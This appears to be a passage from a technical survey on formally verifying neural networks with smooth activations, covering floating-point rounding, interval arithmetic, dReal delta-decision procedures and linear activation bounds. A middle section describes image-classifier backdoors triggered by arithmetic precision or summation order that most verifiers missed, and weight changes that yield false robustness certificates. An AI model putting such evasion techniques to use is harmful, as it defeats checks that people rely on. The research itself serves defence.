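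Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with each of the five implementations and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses looser bounds, did not certify any of the dimmed MNIST images. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false under all five implementations.

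A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network it checks rounds when it runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the difference between two class scores can change as the input changes. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary 32-bit networks, but only for regions with radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people use in practice, his search found none among the certified test images.

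The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate values increase the rounding error about a millionfold. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Of these certificates, at least 24 were false, because Murray found another image within the certified region that the running network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates.

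*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks with hidden backdoors that activate only in certain computing environments. One backdoor uses a neuron that computes ω + 1 − ω with ω = 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A network with this backdoor classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another backdoor depends on the order of summation. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, a network with that backdoor was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

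Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 competition winner. All eight detected the batch-dependent backdoor. None reliably detected the precision backdoor or another triggered only by a few unusual summation orders. No environment in the experiment used those orders, so this backdoor remains a theoretical threat.

These experiments all used ReLU networks, where rounding errors come only from the sums. Networks with tanh or softmax also have errors from the library routines that compute those functions.

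### Outward rounding and interval evaluation

The standard remedy is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, then rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact value.

The running example shows the effect on the piece [0.53, 0.54], which contains the true maximum of about 0.3003. Since tanh is increasing, tanh(2x) is at most tanh(1.08) ≈ 0.79320 and tanh(x) is at least tanh(0.53) ≈ 0.48538. Suppose the verifier can keep only a few decimals:

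| Rounding | Upper bound on f | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| to nearest, two decimals | 0.79 − 0.49 = 0.30 | false, since f reaches 0.3003 |
| outward, two decimals | 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32 | valid, but too weak to prove f < 0.31 |
| outward, three decimals | 0.794 − 0.485 = 0.309 | valid, and proves f < 0.31 on this piece |

Rounding to nearest would therefore let the verifier certify the false claim that f never exceeds 0.30. Outward rounding prevents this, but the wider bounds may be too loose to prove a true claim. For tanh and exp, the verifier also needs a proven limit on the library's error so it can widen the result accordingly.

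An interval that contains the exact value may not contain the value the network computes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval evaluation covers the computed result of a sum if the verifier adds the terms in the same order, and at the same precision, as the deployed network. If the order differs, the interval can miss that result. One example is the sum of 512 ones followed by +2²⁴ and −2²⁴. If the verifier adds from left to right, every intermediate result fits the 32-bit format exactly, so outward rounding leaves the interval at [512, 512]. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ and adds −2²⁴ last rounds away each 1 and returns 0.

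A cruder bound holds for every order of addition. The rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. In this example the bound is about 1,026, so the resulting interval contains 0 but is about 2,000 wide for a sum that equals 512. The bound also does not cover the Winograd algorithm, which rearranges the multiplications as well as the additions.

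GPUPoly, a verifier in ETH Zürich's ERAN toolkit, accounts for rounding. In Murray's tests on five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, it certified almost nothing on four of them.

Jia and Rinard describe another remedy, which changes the network. If every activation value is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀·s₁. As long as the implementation's error stays below half of s₀·s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, so all machines produce the same result. A tanh network would also have to round its activations to multiples of s₀, which would turn tanh into a step function.

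### What current tools do

Many verifiers are still proved sound for real arithmetic but run in ordinary floating point. In *Vertex-Softmax*, which presents a method for bounding attention layers, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) state that their soundness theorems apply to real arithmetic, while their reported results come from standard floating-point PyTorch unless marked otherwise. They add interval-arithmetic checks in an appendix.

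General-purpose software verifiers can in principle analyse the program itself, including its rounding and library calls. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. Supplying the source code of functions such as tanh did not visibly improve the results.

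Murray's own certifier handles the two problems separately. It first bounds how far the real-valued scores can move within the region, then how far rounding can shift the computed scores from the real ones anywhere in that region. It certifies an input only if the winning class's lead exceeds both effects combined. The check takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of them. Murray proved the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the program that runs the check is a separate, unverified implementation. The theory also requires activation functions that add no rounding error, which excludes sigmoid and tanh.

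The same separation would work for the running example if the library had a proven error limit. If each tanh is within two places of the exact value, the computed f differs from the real one by less than 3 × 10⁻⁷. The margin of 0.0097 is more than 30,000 times larger, so a proof over the real numbers also holds for the program. The property σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1 has no margin for error, so its proof has to model the library routine bit by bit.

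## Delta-decision procedures and dReal

A verifier for smooth networks can guarantee that it will finish on every query if it is allowed to loosen each constraint by a small amount δ. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) call a program with this guarantee δ-complete in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. Their theory led to dReal, an open-source SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that satisfy a formula built from constraints with "and" and "or". In dReal, the constraints may contain exp, tanh, sine and many other functions.

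### Delta-weakening and the two answers

A companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012), writes every constraint as t ≥ 0 or t > 0, where t is an expression in the variables. The δ-weakening of a formula replaces t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ and t > 0 with t > −δ. An equation t = 0 can be written as −|t| ≥ 0, so its weakened form is |t| ≤ δ. The limits on the variables stay the same, so the input region does not grow.

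A δ-complete procedure takes a formula and a positive rational number δ, and always ends with one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable": no values of the variables satisfy the original formula
- "δ-satisfiable": some values satisfy the δ-weakening

In verification, the formula describes a violation of the property. In the running example, the property is that f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) stays below 0.31 for x between 0 and 1. The formula is true if some x in that range satisfies f(x) − 0.31 ≥ 0, and its δ-weakening is true if some x in that range satisfies f(x) − 0.31 ≥ −δ.

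An "unsatisfiable" answer means that the original formula has no solution, so it proves the property exactly. A "δ-satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm, because the values found may satisfy only the loosened constraints. If only the loosened formula has a solution, both answers are correct and the procedure may return either.

| δ | Weakened query | Does it have a solution? | Permitted answers |
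|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | f(x) ≥ 0.29 | yes, since f reaches 0.3003 | either |
| 0.005 | f(x) ≥ 0.305 | no | only "unsatisfiable" |

Only "unsatisfiable" is correct for this query when δ is smaller than the margin of 0.0097.

The overlap makes the problem solvable. Let M be the largest value of t over the region. A program that approximates M may never determine whether M is exactly zero or slightly negative. But with enough digits it can always establish either M < 0 or M > −δ, and each of these justifies one of the answers.

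If the solver answers "δ-satisfiable", the user can run the network on the point it returned. If the point violates the property, it is a real counterexample. Otherwise the user can try a smaller δ. Gao and colleagues argue that the answer is useful even without a real violation, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. This argument is reasonable for a collision-avoidance threshold that an engineer chose with some slack, but it does not help with a mathematical identity. For theorem proving, they suggest reducing δ until the answer is "unsatisfiable", which may never happen for a claim with zero margin, such as σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1.

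Gao and colleagues call a formula δ-robust if it is true or its δ-weakening is false. A δ-complete procedure decides every δ-robust formula exactly, but no algorithm can test for δ-robustness where exact decisions are impossible. Such a test would make exact decisions possible, because a formula that failed it would be false, since every true formula is δ-robust, and the δ-complete procedure would decide any formula that passed.

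### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem of Gao and colleagues guarantees a δ-complete procedure if δ > 0, every variable ranges over a bounded interval, and every function is computable. A function is computable in this sense if a program can approximate its value to any requested precision, given good enough approximations of its inputs. Such functions are always continuous. They include exp, sine, absolute value, minimum, maximum and compositions of these functions. The theorem therefore covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and exact GELU.

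For formulas that only assert existence, the proof checks a finite grid of points. With a single inequality g(x) ≥ 0 it works like this:

1. Find a distance ε such that g changes by less than δ/4 between any two points closer than ε. A program can always find one for a computable function on a bounded region.
2. Choose a grid with a point closer than ε to every point of the region, and compute g at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
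3. If some computed value is at least −δ/2, answer "δ-satisfiable". The true value there is above −5δ/8, so the weakened inequality holds.
4. Otherwise answer "unsatisfiable". The true values on the grid are all below −3δ/8, so g is below −δ/8 everywhere.

In the running example f never changes faster than x, so about 800 grid points are enough for δ = 0.005.

Both the tolerance and the bounds are needed if arbitrary computable functions may appear. For any computer program, let a be the sum of 2^(−i) over every i for which the program stops within i steps. This number is computable, and it is zero exactly when the program never stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can decide all constraints of the form a = 0. A tolerance alone does not help if a variable x is unbounded, because a·x = 1 has a solution exactly when a is not zero, and loosening the equation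 slightly does not change that. A bound on x blocks this construction, since a tiny a would require a huge x.

For functions that a program can approximate in polynomial time, such as exp and sine, the δ-relaxed problem is NP-complete. The certificate for "δ-satisfiable" is a single grid point. If the formula also contains "for every", the complexity rises with each alternation between "there exists" and "for every", but stays within PSPACE.

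The theorem also covers solutions of differential equations whose right-hand side is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the state. For such equations, the δ-relaxed problem is PSPACE-complete. *Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014) gives the example of deciding whether a process that starts at x = 0 reaches x = 1. The relaxed problem is to decide whether x can start within δ₁ of 0, follow the equation to within δ₂ and end within δ₃ of 1.

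These complexity results assume that each expression in the formula is a single function that a program can approximate efficiently. Gao and colleagues warn that the computation needed to evaluate nested functions can grow exponentially with the number of nestings, and a deep network is a long chain of nested functions. The NP result therefore does not automatically extend to networks of unlimited depth, although Bournez and colleagues proved an NP result at unlimited depth for their promise problem on networks six neurons wide.

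### Interval constraint propagation

Checking every grid point is wasteful when most of the region is far from a violation. dReal instead uses interval constraint propagation, which works on boxes, with one interval for each variable:

1. Evaluate each constraint on the whole box, using interval arithmetic to enclose all the values it can take there.
2. Prune the box by cutting off parts in which some constraint cannot hold. Repeat until the box stops shrinking, and discard it if nothing remains.
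3. If the remaining box is still too wide, split it in two and repeat the process on each half.
4. If a box survives with every side shorter than a threshold ε, answer "δ-satisfiable" and return the box. If no boxes remain, answer "unsatisfiable".

The threshold must be small enough that no constraint changes by δ or more within a box of that size.

In the running example, a violation needs tanh(2x) ≥ 0.31 + tanh(x). On [0, 1], tanh(x) is at least 0, so tanh(2x) must be at least 0.31, which requires x ≥ 0.160. On the same interval, tanh(2x) is below 0.9641, so tanh(x) must be below 0.6541, which requires x ≤ 0.782. The first pruning reduces [0, 1] to about [0.160, 0.782].

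The same reasoning on the new interval gives about [0.254, 0.703]. The ends keep moving inwards, because an end could only stop at a point where f(x) = 0.31, and no such point exists. In the twelfth round the lower end passes the upper end, so the interval is empty. The procedure returns "unsatisfiable" without splitting, for both δ = 0.02 and δ = 0.005.

A simpler procedure that only evaluates and halves boxes would produce a false alarm at δ = 0.02. Since f changes no faster than x, this procedure may stop once the boxes are narrower than 0.02, which happens at a width of 1/64. On the box [33/64, 34/64], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 0.312 for f. This is above 0.31, so the procedure cannot discard the box and answers "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.005 it has to keep halving, and at a width of 1/128 every upper bound is below 0.31, so it answers "unsatisfiable".

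Gao and colleagues prove that interval constraint propagation is δ-complete exactly when the pruning step meets three requirements:

- It never enlarges a box, since otherwise the procedure might not end.
- It never removes a solution, since otherwise "unsatisfiable" could be wrong.
- It never leaves a box that interval evaluation could rule out, since otherwise "δ-satisfiable" could be wrong. For the equation x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], a faulty pruning step might return the single point x = 1, where the left side is 2.

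When a formula contains "or", a SAT solver, which handles purely logical formulas, first chooses which constraints should hold. Interval constraint propagation then tests that choice.

The boxes have floating-point endpoints, so the interval evaluation needs outward rounding. The resulting proofs still apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to the floating-point implementation that runs.

### What delta means in a deep network

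The effect of δ depends on how the user writes the network as a formula. If the whole network is one expression in its inputs, δ loosens only the output constraint, so a δ-satisfiable point comes within δ of a violation.

The user can also introduce a variable for every neuron and connect the variables with equations. For the running example this gives

y₁ = tanh(2x), y₂ = tanh(x), y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.31

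The weakening lets y₁ exceed tanh(2x) by δ, lets y₂ fall short of tanh(x) by δ, and lowers the threshold by δ, so it allows any x with f(x) ≥ 0.31 − 3δ. With δ = 0.005 the effective threshold is 0.295, which f exceeds for some x, so "δ-satisfiable" is again a permitted answer. "Unsatisfiable" is now guaranteed only if δ is below about 0.0032, a third of the margin.

In deeper networks the errors can multiply. Suppose that the incoming weights of each neuron add up to at most L in absolute value. Since tanh never increases the difference between two numbers, an error of e in one layer causes an error of at most L·e + δ in the next. After k layers the error is at most

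δ·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

For L = 10 and five layers, this is 11,111·δ. A tolerance of 10⁻⁷ per neuron could allow an error of about 0.001 in the fifth layer. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. The bound also gives a crude relation between a tolerance on every neuron and a tolerance on the output, which Isac and colleagues left as an open question.

### Why splitting scales badly

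Halving an interval seven times gives 128 pieces, which is enough for the simple procedure to prove the running example. For a network with ten inputs, the same resolution in every direction needs 128¹⁰ boxes, or about 10²¹, and a network that classifies MNIST images has 784 inputs. Pruning often discards large parts of the region early, but NP-completeness makes it unlikely that any method avoids exponential growth on all queries. People therefore use dReal on queries with few unknowns.

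Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, used dReal to study the effect of storing a network's parameters with fewer digits on a device. Their smallest model predicts the sex of a cat from its height and weight with a single sigmoid neuron. If its three parameters may vary along with the two inputs, the query has five unknowns. Two further networks predict the sex of an Olympic athlete from height and weight, each using three hidden neurons and a sigmoid output. The hidden neurons are ReLUs in one network and linear in the other.

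For parameter changes of up to 0.005, Murthy and colleagues estimated that an athlete's score must be at least about 0.08 from the decision threshold for the ReLU network's predicted label to be safe, and at least about 0.27 for the linear network's. They also estimated the largest possible change in the score, but some of those figures cannot be right. For the ReLU network, the reported maximum falls from 0.166 to 0.0825 when the permitted parameter change doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, but allowing larger changes cannot lower the true maximum.

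Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, verified a much larger network by reducing the number of unknowns. Their network estimates a vehicle's distance to a lane marker from a 16 × 16 pixel camera image, so a direct query would have 256 unknowns. They trained a second network, the decoder, to generate the image from the vehicle's distance and angle to the marker. They then connected the two networks and gave the combination to dReal, which left only distance and angle unknown.

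The decoder has two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and an output layer of 256 sigmoids, one per pixel. The distance estimator averages the pixels in blocks of four and has one layer of 64 tanh neurons. Together they contain 448 nonlinear activations. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and asked for each cell whether the estimate could be wrong by 0.25 metres or more.

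| | Two unknowns | Three unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Permitted error | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undetermined | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The first experiment took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. Counterexamples usually came faster than proofs. The second experiment added an unknown that controls a break in the painted line and also used a different distance estimator. The difference in results is therefore not due only to the extra unknown.

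For an undetermined cell, the user can reduce δ and run dReal again, but Serrano and colleagues point out that this may never give a definite result. The proofs also apply only to images that the decoder can produce. These images scored 0.823 against the originals on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical. A proof for a cell therefore does not rule out an error on a real photograph taken from the same position.

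### Checking one activation at a time

A verifier can also use dReal for a small part of the work. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) generates linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions and uses dReal to check that they are valid. A separate tool then combines the bounds for the whole network. Each dReal query concerns one activation, so it has one unknown, or two for the products in LSTM recurrent networks.

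To check a linear upper bound, LinSyn uses dReal to test whether the activation can rise above the line anywhere in the neuron's pre-activation interval. LinSyn accepts the line only if dReal returns "unsatisfiable", so a false alarm cannot make the result unsound. But a false alarm can make LinSyn reject a valid line that touches the curve, because the margin is zero. LinSyn therefore raises the line by 2δ plus 10⁻⁶ before the check, and by another 10⁻⁶ each time the check fails.

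Paulsen and Wang chose δ = 10⁻⁷. A smaller δ allows slightly tighter linear bounds but usually takes longer. Producing and checking a pair of bounds typically took less than a hundredth of a second, which allowed them to analyse image classifiers with 2,608 and 5,376 neurons. The activations were Swish, the tanh approximation of GELU, and a sigmoid-like function called Log Log.

These networks are far larger than the one Serrano and colleagues gave to dReal whole, but the guarantee is weaker. Although dReal is δ-complete on each small query, the combined verifier works with linear bounds and may fail to prove a true property of the network. The tolerance does not undermine its proofs, because the later calculations use the raised lines, which already allow for it.

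### Lyapunov functions and exists-forall queries

Control engineers use a Lyapunov function V to prove that a system stays near an equilibrium. V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it must not increase as the system moves. To check a given V, a solver looks for a state where one of these conditions fails. If it returns "unsatisfiable", that proves no such state exists.

V can be a neural network. The chain rule gives its rate of change, and the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so both expressions consist of computable functions. The query must exclude a small region around the equilibrium, because V and its rate of change are both zero at the equilibrium and any positive δ would allow a false alarm there.

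A barrier certificate works similarly. It is a function that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. The system therefore cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. If the function is a neural network, dReal can check these conditions in the same way, as long as the system has few state variables.

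Finding V is harder than checking it, because the solver must decide whether some choice of coefficients satisfies the conditions at every state. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extended dReal to such queries. Their procedure keeps a box of possible coefficients and searches for a state at which some choice of coefficients in the box violates the conditions. Fixing that state leaves an inequality in the coefficients alone, which the procedure uses to prune the box. It repeats the search until it finds no further counterexample, splitting the box if necessary.

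The search for a failing state is itself a δ-decision, so it can return a state where nothing fails. Such a state prunes nothing, and the procedure could end with coefficients that do not work. Kong and colleagues prevent this by searching only for failures of at least ε, with a smaller tolerance δ′ for the search. They prove that the whole procedure is δ-complete if δ′ < ε < δ, and used δ′ = 0.98δ and ε = 0.99δ in their experiments. They also move each counterexample to a nearby state where the failure is worse, which makes the pruning more effective. On a four-variable test problem from global optimisation, this reduced the time from 8.2 to 0.19 seconds.

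With δ = 0.05, the procedure found a Lyapunov function for a damped pendulum in 44 seconds and one for the damped Mathieu system, an oscillator with a time-varying spring, in 27 seconds. Both functions were quadratic, with three coefficients and two state variables, so these problems were much smaller than a search over a neural network's weights.

When a solver searches for coefficients, the desired answer is "δ-satisfiable", which provides coefficients guaranteed to satisfy only the loosened conditions. "Unsatisfiable" proves that no suitable coefficients exist. Gao therefore recommends strengthening the constraints in such searches, from t ≥ 0 to t ≥ δ. The pendulum query effectively did this by requiring one expression to exceed 0.5 and another to stay below −0.5, so a tolerance of 0.05 could not change their signs. The oscillator query compared both expressions with zero, which left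 no such margin.

The oscillator also shows how much depends on the bounds of the variables. Kong and colleagues limited time to the range from 0.1 to 1, and obtained

V = 54.6950·x₁x₂ + 90.2849·x₁² + 50.5376·x₂²

A direct calculation confirms that V decreases throughout that range, except at the equilibrium. But at time π/2, when the spring is stiffest, V increases at a rate of about 0.87 in the state x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = −0.76. V is therefore valid for the query given to the solver, but it does not prove that the oscillator is stable at all times.

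## Linear bounds on smooth activations and their error

Most verifiers for large smooth networks bound each activation with one straight line above the curve and one below it. The lines only have to hold on the neuron's pre-activation interval, which is given by a lower and an upper bound on the activation's input. Several line segments per neuron would follow the curve more closely, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* that the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer.

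### Chords and tangents

Let the pre-activation interval run from l to u. The chord is the straight line joining the curve's points at l and u. If the curve is concave (bends downwards) on the interval, the chord is a lower bound and every tangent is an upper bound. If it is convex (bends upwards), these roles swap. Sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so this rule gives both bounds on any interval that does not cross zero. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same rule for the sigmoid.

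If the interval extends to both sides of zero, the chord may cross the curve. On [−1, 1], the chord of tanh lies above the curve for negative inputs and below it for positive ones, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The verifier instead looks for the tangent that passes through the left endpoint. Its touching point d satisfies

(tanh(d) − tanh(l)) / (d − l) = 1 − tanh²(d)

The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but a few steps of bisection solve it. For l = −1, the line touches the curve at about 0.458, and its equation is y = 0.816x + 0.055. Tangents that touch further to the right are also valid upper bounds, but those that touch slightly further to the left cut through the curve near −1. By symmetry, the tangent through the right endpoint gives the lower bound y = 0.816x − 0.055. If d lies beyond u, as it does on [−1, 0.3], the chord is a valid upper bound.

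GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range, so *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) treats the two concave regions and the convex one as separate cases. On [−1, 1], for example, the chord y = 0.5x + 0.341 is the upper bound and the tangent y = 0.5x is a possible lower bound. Intervals that contain √2 or −√2 may again need tangents through an endpoint.

GELU is also not monotone: it falls until x ≈ −0.752, where its value is about −0.170, and then rises. For an increasing function such as tanh, the values at l and u are the smallest and largest outputs on [l, u]. On [−2, 0], GELU has endpoint values of −0.046 and 0 but drops to −0.170 between them, so a verifier that evaluated only the endpoints would be unsound. The horizontal tangent y = −0.170 is a valid lower bound on this interval.

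### The chord error bound

The gap between a function and the line that replaces it is the linearization error. For a chord it has a simple limit. Let c be the chord of a smooth function f on an interval of width h = u − l, and let M be the largest size of the second derivative f″ on that interval. Fix a point x between l and u, and choose the constant K so that the function

g(t) = f(t) − c(t) − K·(t − l)(t − u)

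is zero at t = x. It is also zero at l and u, because the chord meets the curve there. Between two zeros of a smooth function its derivative has a zero, so g′ has at least two zeros and g″ has at least one. Call this last point ξ. The chord is linear, so g″ = f″ − 2K, which gives K = f″(ξ)/2 and therefore

f(x) − c(x) = ½·f″(ξ)·(x − l)(x − u)

The product (x − l)(u − x) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. The chord error is therefore at most M·h²/8, and halving the interval divides this bound by at least four.

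| Function | Largest size of f″ | Where | Chord error bound for h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 | x ≈ ±1.317 | 0.012 |
| tanh | 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 | x ≈ ±0.658 | 0.096 |
| GELU | √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 | x = 0 | 0.100 |

On [0, 1] the chord of tanh is y = 0.762x, and its error is at most 0.082, slightly below the bound of 0.096. The tangent at the midpoint m has the same error bound as the chord, because Taylor's theorem bounds its error by M·(x − m)²/2 and x is at most h/2 from m. If the tangent touches the curve elsewhere, x can be up to h from the point of tangency, so the bound is M·h²/2, which also shrinks by a factor of four when h halves.

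The width h is that of the pre-activation interval. In the running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), the input interval has width 1, but the first neuron receives 2x, so its interval has width 2. Its chord error bound is 0.385, four times that of the other neuron. Large weights therefore make smooth networks harder to bound. On very wide intervals the error bound is useless because it exceeds the whole output range of tanh.

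### Propagating the lines back to the input

Once every activation has its two lines, the verifier combines them into a bound on the output. CROWN and DeepPoly are well-known methods of this kind. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, set out the procedure in detail. To find an upper bound, the verifier does the following:

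1. Start with the linear expression in the outputs that the property limits.
2. Replace each output with its weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Replace each activation with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
4. Continue backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain.
5. For each input, insert its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative.

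The expression stays linear, so each step needs only multiplications and additions. Kern and colleagues note that under mild conditions the result equals what a linear-programming solver would return for the same two lines per activation, with much less computation.

In the running example tanh(2x) has the coefficient 1 and tanh(x) has the coefficient −1, so the verifier needs an upper line for the first and a lower line for the second. On [0, 1] both curves are concave. The lower line for tanh(x) is the chord, 0.762x. The best upper line for tanh(2x) is the tangent at 2x ≈ 1.063, which is 0.381·(2x) + 0.382. Together they give

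f(x) ≤ 0.762x + 0.382 − 0.762x = 0.382

The true maximum is 0.3003, so this bound is too loose to prove the claim f < 0.31. Other lines on [0, 1] do not help, because every valid lower line for tanh(x) lies on or below the chord, and moving the touching point of the tangent in either direction raises the bound at x = 0 or at x = 1. Almost all of the excess comes from the chord, which lies 0.082 below tanh(x) near the point where f reaches its maximum. The verifier has to split the interval to prove the claim with lines like these.

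In deeper networks, the verifier must also compute the pre-activation intervals on which the lines depend. Shi and colleagues describe the usual method, which treats each intermediate layer as the output of a smaller network and propagates bounds from there. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. The errors also build up. Suppose f feeds another tanh neuron with weight 1. The exact pre-activation interval is [0, 0.3003], but the best lines give about [−0.005, 0.382]. This interval is 1.29 times as wide, so the factor h² in the neuron's error bound is 1.66 times as large. The next layer's weights then multiply this error and those from earlier layers, which widens the intervals there further.

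### Which lines are tightest

When several lines are valid, a common rule is to choose the pair with the smallest area between them. The area under a line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best upper line by this measure is the one that is lowest there. For a concave curve, this is the tangent at the midpoint. VeriNet, a verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, uses this rule.

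Zhang and colleagues propose another rule for single neurons. The upper line must meet the curve at u and the lower line must meet it at l, and they choose the lines that meet these conditions with the least area between line and curve. For an increasing activation, these lines never overestimate the neuron's output range. On [−1, 1], the upper line for tanh is y = 0.420x + 0.342, which equals tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 at the right end, while the upper line chosen by area alone reaches 0.871 there. But the gap between the upper and lower lines is 0.683 across the whole interval, compared with 0.109 for the pair chosen by area alone.

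What matters for the proof is the bound on the network's output. Zhang and colleagues call a choice of lines network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a narrower range for any output. In the running example, the rules differ only in where the upper line touches tanh(2x):

| Rule for the upper line | Value of 2x at the touching point | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| smallest area | 1 | 0.420 |
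| exact at the neuron's upper end | 2 | 0.823 |
| best for the network's output | 1.063 | 0.382 |

The ranking can differ in another network. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, which receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The property requires the output to stay positive. The smallest-area lines give an output range of [−0.079, 6.073], which is too loose to prove the property. Tangents at the two endpoints give [0.177, 5.817], which proves it. Lines optimised for the output combine both kinds of line and give [0.307, 5.693].

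Zhang and colleagues prove that their neuron-wise rule is network-wise tightest if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and the first-layer weights attached to any one input all have the same sign. Increasing an input then moves all neurons in the same direction, so they all reach their maximum at one corner of the region and their minimum at another, and the lines are exact at both corners. For tanh(2x) + tanh(x) on [0, 1], the rule gives the exact maximum of about 1.726 at x = 1. The running example doesn't meet the condition because of its minus sign.

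On 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, the rule certified average perturbations 2% to 96% larger than those certified by the three competing methods. The 251% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is in the standard deviation across images, not the average. Restricting the weights also lowers accuracy, to only about 40% on CIFAR-10 images.

When the weights were both positive and negative, as in ordinary networks, the rule did better than the other methods on all 11 convolutional networks. On the 9 fully connected ones, its certified perturbations were about 5% to 12% smaller than those of VeriNet and DeepCert, another verifier that chooses tangents in its own way. VeriNet and DeepCert performed similarly, with VeriNet ahead on 13 of the 20 networks and DeepCert on 7.

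For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent to find the lines that give the tightest bounds on the network's output, which works because the problem is convex. With more layers, the choice of lines in one layer changes the intervals in the next, and the problem is no longer convex. Practical methods therefore search for good lines without guaranteeing that they are the best.

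### Lines for arbitrary activations

Most verification tools once had no handcrafted linear bounds for activations such as Swish and GELU. AutoLiRPA, a library that propagates linear bounds, handled these activations by breaking them into simpler operations. Paulsen and Wang show how loose the resulting bounds can be, using Swish, x·σ(x), on [−1.5, 5.5]. AutoLiRPA bounds σ(x) first and then bounds the product as if x and σ(x) could vary almost independently. This gives the lower bound −0.15x − 0.495, which is −1.32 at x = 5.5, where Swish is about 5.48.

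Paulsen and Wang's LinSyn bounds the function as a whole. It samples evenly spaced points on the curve and uses a linear program to find the line that lies on or above all the samples and has the smallest area under it. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, this line passes through the samples at 0.25 and 1.5. The curve rises up to 0.016 above the line between those two points. LinSyn estimates this excess with a local optimiser and raises the line accordingly before the dReal check.

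On a convolutional network with GELU for MNIST digits, LinSyn certified 72% of the test images in 814 seconds, while AutoLiRPA at the time certified 1% in 359 seconds. With Swish, LinSyn certified 76% in 796 seconds and AutoLiRPA 34% in 15 seconds. Across the benchmarks, LinSyn's output intervals were often two to five times narrower.

LinSyn chooses each line for its own neuron. Optimising lines for the final output requires many rounds of adjustment, and a new dReal check for every line in every round would be too slow. The method of Kern and colleagues, SLiR, avoids this by choosing only the slope m freely and calculating the offset as

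b(m) = max of f(x) − m·x over the pre-activation interval

The line m·x + b(m) is a valid upper bound for every m, so the bound stays sound when gradient descent changes the slopes. For tanh, the maximum that defines b(m) is either at an end of the interval or where 1 − tanh²(x) = m, so tanh(x) = ±√(1 − m). In the running example, m = 0.381 gives tanh(2x) = 0.787 and an offset of 0.382, which is the best bound on f found above.

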